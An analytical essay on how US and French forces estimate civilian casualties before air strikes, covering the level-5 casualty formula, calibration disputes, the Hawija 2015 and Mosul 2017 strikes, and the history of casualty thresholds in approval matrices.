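At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define acceptable risk as a probability below 10 percent of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected in open country in a summer uniform. The edge of the hazard area marks this limit. If ten people stood just outside it, each with a risk close to 10 percent, nearly one of them would be seriously wounded on average, yet the estimate would be low. The real risk will often be smaller, because the distances include allowances for error. But a low estimate means only that the risk is within the limit, so people may still be hurt.

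At level 4 the limit is 1 percent and concerns damage to buildings near the target. The 2015 instruction applies it to civilian structures generally, although accounts of the system sometimes present it as a stricter standard for critical infrastructure. The wording is unclear because one passage limits the damage to less than 1 percent of the structure, and another limits the probability of damage to less than 1 percent.

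The method uses the building as a proxy for the people inside it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that civilians at this stage are indoors, where the main dangers are structural collapse and flying debris. They add that nobody has yet characterized the debris thrown by a blast, although forces have seen it become a significant hazard in operations. The 1 percent limit may therefore protect a person behind a window much less than the figure suggests.

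The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a body under the armed services' logistics commands, builds the tables of distances in coordination with the Joint Staff's targeting division. The limits on risk are defined as "predetermined, acceptable", but the definition does not identify the person or office that accepted them. Commanders may try additional ways of reducing harm, but every estimate must include the distances from the tables.

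The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude the method from live-fire training because it allows more risk than they would accept there. One reason to accept more risk in an attack is that, unlike a training exercise, it sometimes cannot wait. Still, the difference shows that physics alone did not produce the 10 percent figure.

French doctrine is more open than American doctrine about the choice of how much risk to civilians to accept. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes a method that has the same five levels as the American one and is compatible with it. The Defence Staff, the headquarters of the French armed forces, decides how much risk is acceptable. The doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples and allows the figure to differ between theatres of operations. It also assigns each level to a particular rank of decision-maker,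 so harder cases automatically go to more senior officers.

Under the French approach, civilians who voluntarily gather at a place to discourage an attack also keep their protection if they don't physically block the forces, and analysts must include them in the estimate. Under the American definition, officers could leave out some of these people.

### The casualty formula

At level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet, with one line for each building or outdoor place that the attack would affect. The formula for a line is:

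estimated casualties = floor area × fraction affected × (people per 1,000 square feet ÷ 1,000) × casualty factor

The floor area is length times width times the number of floors. The fraction affected is the share of the place within the relevant distance, in steps of 5 percent. The density comes from a regional table that lists a figure for each kind of place by day, by night and for special occasions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these tables. The casualty factor, either 1.0 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected part whom the method counts as casualties. It is generally 1.0 for people outdoors and for buildings close to the point of impact, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half of the hazard area reaches.

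Suppose a one-story building measuring 50 by 30 feet stands behind the warehouse. A quarter of its 1,500 square feet of floor area, or 375 square feet, lies in the hazard area. The casualty factor is 1.0. The densities in this example are invented.

| How the building appears in the records | People per 1,000 square feet (invented) | Calculation | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 8 | 375 × 8 ÷ 1,000 × 1.0 | 3 |
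| School | 40 | 375 × 40 ÷ 1,000 × 1.0 | 15 |
| Not recorded | none | no line on the worksheet | 0 |

The building, the weapon and the arithmetic are the same in all three rows. The estimate ranges from 0 to 15 because it depends on how someone had classified the building, perhaps an analyst who chose a function code years ago. If the casualty threshold were 5, the strike would count as low in two of the rows and go up for review in the third. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would not catch a mistake in the classification.

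The time of day can have a similar effect. A table might list 40 people in a school by day and none by night. If displaced families sleep in the classrooms, the estimate for a night strike is still zero, and planners may choose to strike at night for that reason. Analysts should replace the table's density with better local information if they have it, but someone must have noticed the families, and the new estimate holds only as long as observers keep watching the school.

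The method is often cautious where information is missing. The densities start from the usual maximum for each activity. Analysts who cannot establish who lives in a tent must use the figure for poor village housing, and the staff must document their observations if they estimate that a strike near a cemetery will cause no casualties. These precautions apply only to places that someone has entered on the worksheet.

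### Where judgment enters the estimate

The table marks each step of the method as computation or as one of the four kinds of judgment.

| Step | Computation or judgment |
|---|---|
| Fix the 10 percent and 1 percent limits, the densities and the casualty factors | Setting a value in advance |
| Confirm that somebody has identified the target | Computation for the analyst; classifying for whoever identified it |
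| Outline the target and describe what its parts are for | Classifying |
| Confirm that the target is valid under the rules of engagement | Computation for the analyst if the validation board has already decided |
| Decide whether civilians also use the target | Classifying |
| Draw the hazard area | Computation |
| Find the protected places and people inside it | Classifying |
| Recognize a danger from chemicals or flooding | Classifying, followed by computer modelling |
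| Compare distances at levels 2 to 4 | Computation |
| Decide what nearby buildings are made of | Classifying |
| Decide which nearby building should govern the estimate | Weighing caution and speed against a more exact figure |
| Measure the floor area and the fraction affected | Computation |
| Take the density from the table | Computation |
| Replace the table's density with local information | Classifying the information as good enough |
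| Pick the casualty factor | Computation |
| Compare the total with the casualty threshold | Computation, using a value set in advance |
| Decide whether the harm would be excessive | Weighing |
| Wait, ask for a newer image or call off the strike | Departing from the procedure |

When choosing the governing building, an analyst can base the estimate on the nearest building, the weakest one, or each building separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that using a weaker building can produce a higher casualty estimate. They leave the choice to the analyst, who must be consistent and tell the commander the estimate's assumptions. They describe the method as "simple and repeatable", but this holds only for analysts who make the same choice.

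US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily in early 2021 that the method was not "an algorithm or computer program" but a deliberate process, and that the software needs direct input from trained analysts. This is a fair description of level 1, but it is less convincing for the comparisons and multiplications that follow, where a trained analyst who departs from the expected answer has usually made a mistake. The Joint Targeting School allows 90 minutes for the practical exam with an electronic worksheet and 105 minutes with a calculator, a clear sign that the work involves computation.

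Software has therefore been able to take over much of this work without removing any judgment. A 2019 Air Force document described DCiDE, a program for these estimates, as mandatory across the armed services. If a program also proposes what each building is, or how many people live there, the officer who receives the finished estimate may not see which parts the program proposed rather than looked up.

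### Omissions and field estimates

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders not to treat the method's values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They describe the estimates as perishable and rule out presenting a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

The method's most important omission is passers-by, people in passing cars and anyone else whose presence cannot be predicted with reasonable certainty. It also excludes people using a canal, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff regard them as transient. Analysts must include foreseeable crowds, such as spectators at a football match, and should study daily routines around the target so that planners can avoid gatherings.

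The method also assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require an estimate for guns that fire directly at what the crew can see, including aircraft guns up to a certain calibre. They reason that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds land, not from a large explosion. Gunships like the one in Kunduz carry such guns. The law of war still applies to these attacks, so the commander has to consider proportionality without a standard estimate.

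Troops who have little time can make a field estimate. It typically comes from an air controller on the ground, an artillery observer or an aircrew, usually as a spoken call, whereas certified analysts in an operations centre produce the formal version. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the field estimate a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. They want someone in the approval chain to be a certified analyst and the estimate to be recorded for later review. These conditions are sensible, but the person making the estimate may be under fire and may be seeing the building for the first time, and has to do the level 1 classification in minutes from whatever is visible.

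Commanders may not approve a strike based on the estimate alone, and under the 2015 instruction the estimate should not be the sole justification for delaying an attack on a lawful target either. An analyst who believes that an estimate of 15 civilian casualties is too high for a minor target must therefore argue that the strike would be disproportionate. This is legally reasonable, since the number alone cannot show whether 15 casualties are excessive. In practice, it gives the analyst, who may know best how uncertain the number is, little power to stop a strike.

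### The dispute over calibration

Casualty estimates can be checked by comparing analysts' predictions with the actual casualties from the strikes. According to a 2018 study that Larry Lewis co-wrote, nobody had ever calibrated the formal process in this way. In 2010, a Joint Staff study that Lewis also co-wrote had called for tests against real-world data.

The Pentagon replied in 2021 that there was no need for statistics on how well its estimating software worked. Mike Howard, a spokesman, told Defense Daily that civilian casualties have many causes, including the enemy's conduct and the circumstances of each operation. He said it was "generally not practical" to isolate the effect of one tool. The Pentagon also said that the process was rigorous and that it routinely updated the method with analyses of weapons and strikes.

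Lewis strongly disagreed. He argued that such statistics are practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. He also described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings kill civilians whom nobody anticipated when approving the strike. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting at the Pentagon before becoming military adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, said that in more than 20 years he had not seen the military reconcile its predictions with the outcomes. Investigators had visited strike sites in Afghanistan, but he said the visits stopped in 2015. Garlasco had investigated air strikes in dangerous places for the United Nations, and thought the Pentagon could do the same.

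Garlasco also doubted the models' inputs. When he worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the planners used old census figures, which biased the models. He later worked with an American university on better data, such as aggregated mobile phone records that show when people are in an area.

The Pentagon dropped the casualty threshold in 2018. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said he would have worried less about the change if commanders had good feedback on their errors, but he saw no evidence that the estimates were properly calibrated.

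Howard answered a different question from the one Lewis asked. Measuring how many lives a program has saved requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is hard for the reasons Howard gave. Checking the calibration of the estimates requires only the estimate and the outcome for each strike. If a command reviewed 200 strikes with an estimate of zero and found civilian casualties in 20, it would not yet know why, but it could tell the next commander that estimates of zero have been wrong one time in ten.

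The worksheet would also help investigators find out why an estimate was wrong. If an attack hurts 15 people where the analyst predicted 3, they can check whether the records listed the wrong kind of building, the assumed density was too low, or the weapon's effects reached further than the table predicted. The effects tables are probably the best tested part, since they draw on weapons tests, physical models and observations from combat. Much less is known about how accurate the densities and building classifications are in a town that people are fleeing.

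Comparing estimates with actual casualties is practical but difficult. Commands often cancel or change strikes with high estimates, so they would mostly learn how accurate the low ones are. Counting the dead under rubble in enemy territory is hard, and a command that looks only at video from the air will tend to confirm its own estimate. The casualty counts therefore have to come partly from people outside the strike cell, including witnesses and independent investigators.

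According to the 2018 study, as quoted by Defense Daily, the method may overestimate casualties in some situations, and correcting this would give commanders more freedom. Better calibration therefore need not always mean fewer strikes, and the military would have its own reason to check the method's accuracy. Lewis blamed the failure to do so on the lack of an office with the responsibility and money for the work.

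In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy on civilian harm that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians are. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Because the Pentagon limits access to version E of the instruction, issued in 2024, outsiders cannot check whether it requires staff to compare casualty estimates with outcomes. Even if it does, staff would need records of the outcomes. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff working on civilian protection, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

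Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces killed hundreds of civilians between the cuts and August 2026. They write that the reaction might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

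## Estimates that left out the explosives: Hawija 2015 and Mosul 2017

The US method for estimating civilian casualties leaves out secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off explosives already at the target. This omission, rather than a misclassified building or old population figures, is why the estimates for Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2017 were wrong. In both Iraqi cities, coalition aircraft hit their intended Islamic State target, and secondary explosions killed most of the civilians who died.

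The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify the omission on the grounds that the resulting harm "cannot be consistently measured or predicted". They give a weapons cache and fuel tanks for military equipment as examples, and tell commanders to "remain cognizant" of any additional risk. The worksheet has no line for this risk, and the risk does not raise the level of approval the strike needs. The commander receives an estimate that leaves out the explosives and must correct it by judgment, with no guidance on how.

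Unpredictability cannot fully explain the omission. The danger from a toxic cloud also depends on how much toxic material a plant is storing, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff require an estimate, which the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency produces with computer models. If an attack could break a dam, the Naval Oceanographic Office estimates the casualties from the flood. No office is assigned to make a similar estimate for the explosives in a bomb factory.

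### Hawija: a bomb factory beside homes

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija where the Islamic State built car bombs. The warehouses stood in an industrial zone with three residential neighbourhoods in a half circle around it. At least 70 civilians died, according to a Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager* gives a toll of at least 85. PAX and its partners interviewed 119 people directly affected by the strike, according to PAX's *Summary of humanitarian needs in Hawija* (2025). A US summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged.

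Intelligence services located the site in December 2014 and watched it until May. A targeting team at Langley air base in Virginia had four reports describing it as a car-bomb factory and weapons cache. A US office that specialised in improvised bombs added that vehicles could drive through the warehouses. Between December and April, analysts saw activity inside the compound in only three of thirteen sets of images. During vetting, the CIA agreed that the Islamic State probably used the site, but commented that the homes next to it created a potential for collateral damage.

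Planners first proposed five heavy bombs. According to the commission, the estimate for this attack was apparently "5 high", above the coalition's casualty threshold of zero at the time. The planners therefore had to change the attack, and the final estimate predicted no civilian casualties. The Intercept (2022), which examined US documents on the strike, reports that the planners expected the weapons to affect only one civilian structure, a shed.

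Changing the weapons reduces the harm from the weapons themselves but leaves the same explosives in the warehouses. The estimate therefore fell from high to low, although the greatest danger had not changed. A commander who compared the two estimates could easily have concluded that the planners had solved the problem.

On 29 May a board validated the target at 15:00, and at 18:00 the coalition's commander, a US general, approved it and told the staff to speed up the strike. According to United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), he expected the strike to "moderately degrade" the group's ability to build car bombs for its offensives in the area.

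Planners needed no further intelligence to know that a car-bomb factory contains explosives. The US Army's investigator concluded that people should assume an attack on such a place will cause secondary explosions "to some degree". The US chief of targets wrote afterwards that nobody could have predicted the size of the explosion, and that may be true.

The staff could have asked specialists how much explosive it would take to destroy the homes about 500 feet to the north, and whether a car-bomb factory could plausibly hold that much, instead of trying to predict how much the warehouses held. The answer would have been rough, but the commander could have weighed it against a moderate benefit.

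He might still have approved the strike. The Islamic State had been sending more car bombs against towns and checkpoints since late April, and these attacks often killed many civilians. The commission thinks this strongly influenced him. It concludes that he knowingly took a risk by going ahead with little intelligence when he knew there was a neighbourhood nearby. But nobody was under fire from the warehouses, so he had time to ask.

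The commission also concludes that Dutch and American personnel should have known that people lived in the industrial zone as well as working there. Displaced families had recently joined them. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de commissie-Sorgdrager naar de Nederlandse wapeninzet* (2025), a member of the Dutch parliament said that the military had judged the risks through Western eyes and ignored public UN reports on the population. Industrial estates in the Netherlands are mostly empty at night. The Dutch moved the strike from 21:00 to midnight, which the commission's addendum, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), calls careful. The change probably meant fewer passers-by, but it did not protect families sleeping in the zone.

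### The officer with the red card

Each country that flew strikes for the coalition had a "red card holder", an officer who checked every proposed strike against the law of war and national rules and could refuse it. The Dutch red card holder was formally the commander of the F-16 detachment in Jordan. He delegated the task to two pilots at the air operations centre in Qatar, who arrived on 11 and 18 May 2015, the second about two weeks before the Hawija strike. Until then, one officer had done the job alone, working an average of 16 hours a day without days off.

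The two pilots could refuse a strike or ask for changes, and they had to consult their superiors if they had doubts. But they had little information with which to judge a strike. The Netherlands does not belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the Dutch saw only part of the intelligence, sometimes by looking over an American colleague's shoulder. Their lawyer was in Jordan and did not start work in Qatar until late June. No expert from the Dutch military intelligence service joined them until mid-2016.

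The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command also told the commission that the partners had agreed not to challenge each other's intelligence: "Intel was intel and we trusted each other." According to the addendum, a Dutch officer in Qatar reported in October 2014 that he was not allowed to see the calculations behind a collateral damage estimate and had to trust that they were right. That month, the military intelligence service warned the head of the armed forces that Dutch staff could not see the underlying data. Its plan for improvement required dozens of extra posts, but the government had already told parliament the maximum number of troops for the mission.

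The two pilots could accept strikes up to "5 low" on their own authority, which meant an estimate of no casualties because the threshold was zero. Above that, they had to refuse or consult. One of them recalled a proposed attack on a chlorine plant with an estimate of "5 high", which the Netherlands declined after discussion with The Hague. The estimate for the bomb factory fell within the pilots' authority, so they had to consult only if they had doubts. The chlorine and the explosives could both hurt people far beyond the reach of the bombs, but the estimation method included only the chlorine.

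The Dutch did sometimes refuse without such a prompt. In May 2015 they turned down a mission after additional video showed civilians near the target. Denmark was better placed to do this because it had sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar with its red card holder from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was usually because their intelligence officer found the intelligence too poor.

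In May 2015 Dutch ministers assured parliament that the pilot provided a further check by looking at the target's surroundings and assessing the risks again. Pilots could do this on missions in support of ground troops. In October 2014, for example, a Dutch pilot steered a falling bomb onto waste ground because two unidentified vehicles had appeared. But pilots told the commission that on planned strikes like Hawija they often released their bombs from kilometres away, too far to see whether civilians were nearby. They also had no means of judging the intelligence. The pilot at Hawija was a human in the loop because he released the weapon, but he could not make the assessment that the ministers described.

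### Mosul: two snipers and a house full of people

On 17 March 2017, Iraqi special forces were advancing through the Jadida district of Mosul when two snipers opened fire on them from the second floor of a house. Coalition aircraft dropped one guided bomb on the house at 8:24 in the morning. The building collapsed, killing the snipers, 101 civilians sheltering below them and four people next door. These figures come from *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), by the US Air Force brigadier general who led the American investigation. He could not establish whether another 36 people had been in the house. In records that Airwars (2022) published, the Iraqi military reported 61 dead, civil defence workers reported at least 137 bodies, and some claims reached 230 or more.

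Iraqi commanders had requested the strike. A coalition strike cell in Erbil examined the intelligence on enemy forces, earlier reports on the civilian population and the position of friendly troops. The commander there who held target engagement authority identified the snipers and approved the strike, expecting its effects to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. Investigators found traces of other explosives, and a crater at the back of the house, away from where the bomb had entered. Isler concluded that fighters had stored explosives in the house with more than four times the power of the bomb's charge.

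Iraqi soldiers had watched the area for three days and could see the house directly, but neither they nor the coalition's surveillance saw civilians enter or use it. Isler told reporters that the forces believed only fighters were inside, according to the Washington Examiner's *ISIS booby traps responsible for more than 100 civilian deaths in Iraq*. He does not explain in his summary how more than 100 people went unseen. They may have arrived before the soldiers began watching, or moved through holes that fighters had knocked in the walls between houses. When civilians have good reason to stay indoors, watching a house from outside is a poor way to tell whether any are inside.

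The commander who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and Isler finds that nobody could have predicted their presence. But the coalition and its Iraqi allies had observed fighters forcing families out of their homes in the district and planting explosives there. A neighbour's house was an obvious place where evicted families might shelter, and in this case a well-known neighbour had invited them in. A person who connected these observations could have asked the Iraqi soldiers where the families had gone, or whether they could deal with two snipers without bombing a house.

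Isler argues that leaving the snipers in place would have led to unacceptable losses for the Iraqis. The soldiers were under fire, the assault had begun only about an hour and a half earlier, and nothing known at the time set this house apart from others. His conclusion about this one strike is therefore defensible.

The strike was the sixth of 81 coalition attacks supporting the advance that day. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of hitting a house that contained both hidden families and stored explosives, an officer considering one strike could reasonably call that unlikely. Over 81 strikes, however, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁸¹, or about 56 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and some of the attacks may not have hit houses, but small risks add up in this way at any realistic figure. The method estimates each strike separately, so an officer who is aware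 of the risk in each one may never see the total.

Pulse Nigeria reports that officials also said the Islamic State might have rigged the house with explosives and used the snipers to provoke an air strike. If so, the snipers were a warning sign for anyone who knew of the tactic.

### Did the information fail, or did the estimate end the questions?

Both US investigations support the view that the procedure worked and the information was inadequate. Isler found that the coalition had followed the law and the rules of engagement in Mosul. The Hawija investigator found that nobody had broken a rule and called the method "legally and doctrinally sound". The Dutch commission mainly concluded that the intelligence services failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. The Dutch apology, quoted in Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, was for an error "based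 on inaccurate intelligence".

This explanation fits the civilians in the Mosul house but not the explosives in Hawija. If observers had reported more than 100 people in the Mosul house, the strike cell could have used that information and would presumably have looked for another way to stop the snipers. In Hawija, the intelligence correctly identified the building as a bomb factory, but the analysts had no place to enter the weight of the explosives inside. Even an exact figure from an agent would have left the estimate unchanged. It could have helped only a commander who was already considering more than the estimate.

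The investigator's best evidence that the Hawija explosion was unforeseeable is a comparison with thirteen other strikes on bomb factories, none of which caused damage that would have led anyone to expect such an explosion. Some of those strikes came after Hawija, so the commander could not have known about them. Thirteen is also a small number. If one factory in ten held enough explosives to devastate its surroundings, thirteen strikes would still cause no disaster about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The comparison shows that such explosions were not routine, but not that the risk was low enough to accept next to homes.

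United States Army Central also reports that the attack was not "expected to cause" civilian casualties, which is the language of the proportionality rule. That expectation rested partly on an estimate that left out the explosion. When harm comes from something the estimation method excludes, a review that accepts the estimate as a measure of what people could expect will nearly always find the strike proportionate.

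The other explanation is that a finished estimate discouraged people from asking what it left out. This is harder to prove, because people do not record the questions they did not ask. The strongest evidence is the arrangement in Qatar, where the result of the estimate determined whether the Dutch pilots had to consult anyone. The investigator's wording also suggests this. He writes that people understood the risk of secondary explosions and "mitigated" it through "procedural measures", but the released text names no measure that would have reduced the danger from explosives in the warehouses.

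An estimate can also become outdated before a strike. The law and policy site Just Security describes another Dutch strike, on a building that the Islamic State had used to house its members and their families. US Central Command had calculated the estimate seven weeks earlier. By the time of the attack, the members had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. The strike killed everyone in the building.

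Some evidence also counts against this explanation. When the first estimate for Hawija was too high, the planners changed the attack, and the Dutch then moved the strike to a later hour. But both changes addressed dangers that people had learned from the method to look for, such as the power of the bombs and the presence of people near the target. The commission's finding that the US commander knowingly took a risk is a more serious objection, because it suggests that he saw the gap and accepted it. If so, the estimate did not mislead him, and his judgment was at fault or at least open to dispute.

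The most likely account of Hawija is that the staff knew the factory contained explosives, and the estimate gave them no reason to find out what that meant for the neighbours. In Mosul, there is little sign that an estimate stopped anyone from asking further questions. The officers had soldiers under fire and very little time.

### What changed afterwards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their instruction in December 2015, six months after Hawija, and cited the war against the Islamic State as one source of lessons for the new version. They kept the passage on secondary explosions that the Hawija investigator had quoted from the old version, so the officers who approved the Mosul strike 21 months after Hawija still had only the advice to remain cognizant of such explosions. The commission notes that the Americans did change their targeting procedures after the Hawija investigation, and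 they replaced their standards for developing targets in 2016. Isler's published summary contains no recommendations.

The Netherlands improved its staffing slowly. Before the strike, it had decided to send the lawyer to Qatar, but he arrived afterward. The intelligence expert followed in 2016, and a Dutch cell to support targeting was not ready until late 2019.

The Dutch government took even longer to acknowledge the outcome. On 9 June 2015 officials showed the defence minister a video, 2 minutes and 17 seconds long, that staff had edited for publicity and that left out the damage to the neighbourhoods. Two weeks later the government told parliament that it knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties, a statement the commission calls incorrect. The public did not learn until 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike.

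The defence ministry told the commission that the footage from the morning after the strike no longer existed. It turned up at a Dutch air base in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. It showed that the explosion had flattened the industrial zone and destroyed part of a neighbouring residential area, where the estimate had predicted no casualties. The commission reopened its inquiry and published the addendum in January 2026. The defence minister visited Hawija the same month, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026). Airwars reports that the ministry has also released the locations of its strikes against the Islamic State, to within 100 metres, and is working with outside organisations to review its policy on protecting civilians.

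## The casualty threshold and the approval matrix, 2001 to 2018

The Dutch officers who checked strikes at the air operations centre in Qatar could accept the Hawija strike on their own authority because its casualty estimate did not exceed the threshold. From the invasion of Iraq in 2003 until 2018, US forces used such limits, under different names, to determine which commander could approve a strike.

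### From orders to a table

Many of the rules of engagement concern authority. The President or the Secretary of Defense decides who may approve which strikes in an operation and sets the casualty threshold. Under the 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regional commanders could set their own threshold if Washington did not set one. Staff can write these rules as an approval matrix, which lists the rank of commander who can approve a strike for each combination of target type, casualty estimate and circumstances. A commander of that rank has target engagement authority for the strike.

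Governments usually classify the real matrices. This one is invented, with a threshold of 5:

| Kind of strike (invented) | Estimate of 0 | Estimate of 1 to 5 | Estimate above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, on a purely military target | Brigade commander | Task force commander | Secretary of Defense |
| Planned, on a target that civilians also use | Task force commander | Regional commander | Secretary of Defense |
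| Troops under fire | Commander on the spot | Commander on the spot | Commander on the spot |

The analyst has recorded the building behind the enemy's vehicle repair warehouse as a house and estimates 3 casualties, so the task force commander decides whether to strike. If the records listed the building as a school, the estimate would be 15 and the Secretary of Defense would decide.

Suppose the task force also wants to strike a telephone exchange that serves both the enemy army and the town. The estimate is 12 casualties by day, when staff and customers are inside, and 2 by night. A day strike needs the Secretary's approval, while the regional commander can approve a night strike. Under the US method, if the estimate for any one period is at or below the threshold, the analyst may call the target low and add a restriction such as "Night attack only". A training example by Van Hoofstat (2017),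 in *Targeting*, applies the same restriction to an enemy headquarters in Tripoli with an estimate of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night.

Looking up a strike in the matrix is computation, but people used judgment to fill in its cells and must use it again to classify each strike beforehand. Classifying the circumstances matters most, because troops under fire can strike without a formal estimate. In 2007, Colonel Gary Crowder, deputy director of the air operations centre in Qatar, said of such strikes that "that is where you see most of the civilians being killed" (Salon, *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*). Some US units later relied too heavily on claims of self-defence and so avoided the limits that senior commanders had imposed, according to Margulies in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

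### Above the threshold

An estimate above the threshold, labeled "5 High", makes a target "sensitive". The command must then send the target through Sensitive Target Approval and Review, where the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the final decision unless orders have delegated it.

A target can be sensitive for other reasons. If planners cannot keep a weapon's effects from crossing a border, the strike needs this review even if it endangers no civilians. The same can apply to a strike that might cause a flood or have serious political consequences, so a president can refuse a lawful strike because it would anger an ally. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* notes that regional commanders typically set the criteria in their plans, orders and rules of engagement.

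The regional command has to supply the information reviewers need to evaluate proportionality. A senior US Central Command official told Human Rights Watch, which investigated the 2003 air war in Iraq, that the command briefed 24 to 28 targets with high civilian casualty estimates all the way up to President Bush. The briefings covered what each target was used for and how many civilian casualties to expect even in the best circumstances. Bush therefore had both sides of the proportionality comparison, but he had no independent way to check either, because the casualty estimate and the account of the target's importance both came from the command that wanted to strike it.

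### A number to settle an argument

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who led the cell in charge of the drones, told Defense Daily that the air commander, Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, wanted to fire, but that a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida stopped him because four people near Omar might be civilians. Gersten said they were bodyguards and that his team had been watching for three days. The lawyer answered that Gersten could not prove it. Omar drove away and the drone lost him. Afghan officials said in 2015 that he had died of tuberculosis in 2013.

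In Gersten's view, the drone had changed who took part in such decisions. Its video reached people far from the battlefield, who had time to discuss a strike that a commander or even a pilot would once have judged alone. A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says the limits were mainly meant to answer lawyers and "other second guessers". With an agreed limit of six, Wald could have gone ahead, since four people were near the target.

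In the Kandahar dispute, the lawyer and the drone team disagreed on how to classify the four people. A limit of six would have let Wald fire without settling that question. The law would still have required him to weigh four possible civilian deaths against the advantage of killing Omar, though the comparison was probably easy for a target of his importance. The same limit would have been a poor guide for a strike on a minor commander.

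Gersten had lost the argument and told this story about twenty years later, so it may not fully explain the threshold's origin. Senior officers had worried about such numbers before. In 1991, after US aircraft bombed the al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed about 288 Iraqis sheltering there, General Norman Schwarzkopf began personally reviewing every proposed target, according to Salon. The later threshold introduced a number, fixed in advance, that would trigger a review.

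### Thirty in Iraq

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the threshold was 30 expected civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, then chief of high-value targeting at the Pentagon, called it "the magic number". If planners expected a strike to kill 30 civilians, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President Bush had to sign off. Other accounts say this approval was required for more than 30.

Garlasco said that about 300 targets were over the limit in January 2003. Planners cut the list to about 25 by changing how they would attack them. Washington approved all of the remaining targets except the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, where foreign journalists were staying.

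The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch gave a similar figure for the list and said that US forces struck twenty of the targets. According to a New York Times report from July 2003, the Air Force general Michael Moseley said that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. His figure may be higher because it includes targets that emerged during the war, while the others described a list from before it. Refusals were rare in every account. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, calls the approval "pretty much pro forma".

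The threshold still seems to have had a large effect, because planners had already brought the casualty estimates for some 275 targets below it before anyone in Washington saw the list. Planners may have wanted to avoid a review, but they also have a legal duty to reduce harm. That duty still applies at an estimate of 29, but the procedure gave a planner who had cut an estimate from 45 to 29 no further reason to look for a way to reach 10. Garlasco later said on television that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem".

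The limit did little for civilians when the information was bad, because without a sound casualty estimate nobody could tell whether a strike would exceed it. US forces launched fifty hastily planned strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none killed its intended target. The four that Human Rights Watch examined closely killed 42 civilians. Planners had relied heavily on satellite phone signals, which located a caller only to within 100 metres. A Pentagon source said that Central Command had felt too short of time to make adequate casualty estimates for all of the strikes.

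Garlasco left the Pentagon for Human Rights Watch and went to Iraq. The Week's *The warrior who sheathed his sword* describes him standing at the crater of a strike he had helped plan, which killed 17 civilians but not its intended target. If the limit counted deaths, even an accurate estimate of 17 would not have sent the strike to Washington for approval.

### Zero, with exceptions

The threshold acquired its official name, non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, by 2011. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, from 2016, reports that the military proposes the value and that the Secretary of Defense and the President approve it. Different forces in the same country could have different values. The public numbers come mostly from leaks and interviews:

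| Campaign | Reported threshold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Garlasco and others |
| Iraq, around 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the surge of US troops | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, most targets under President Obama | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, 2016 | 5 | BuzzFeed News |

The numbers are only roughly comparable. Officers and reporters usually speak of deaths, whereas the 2015 instruction defines a casualty to include the wounded.

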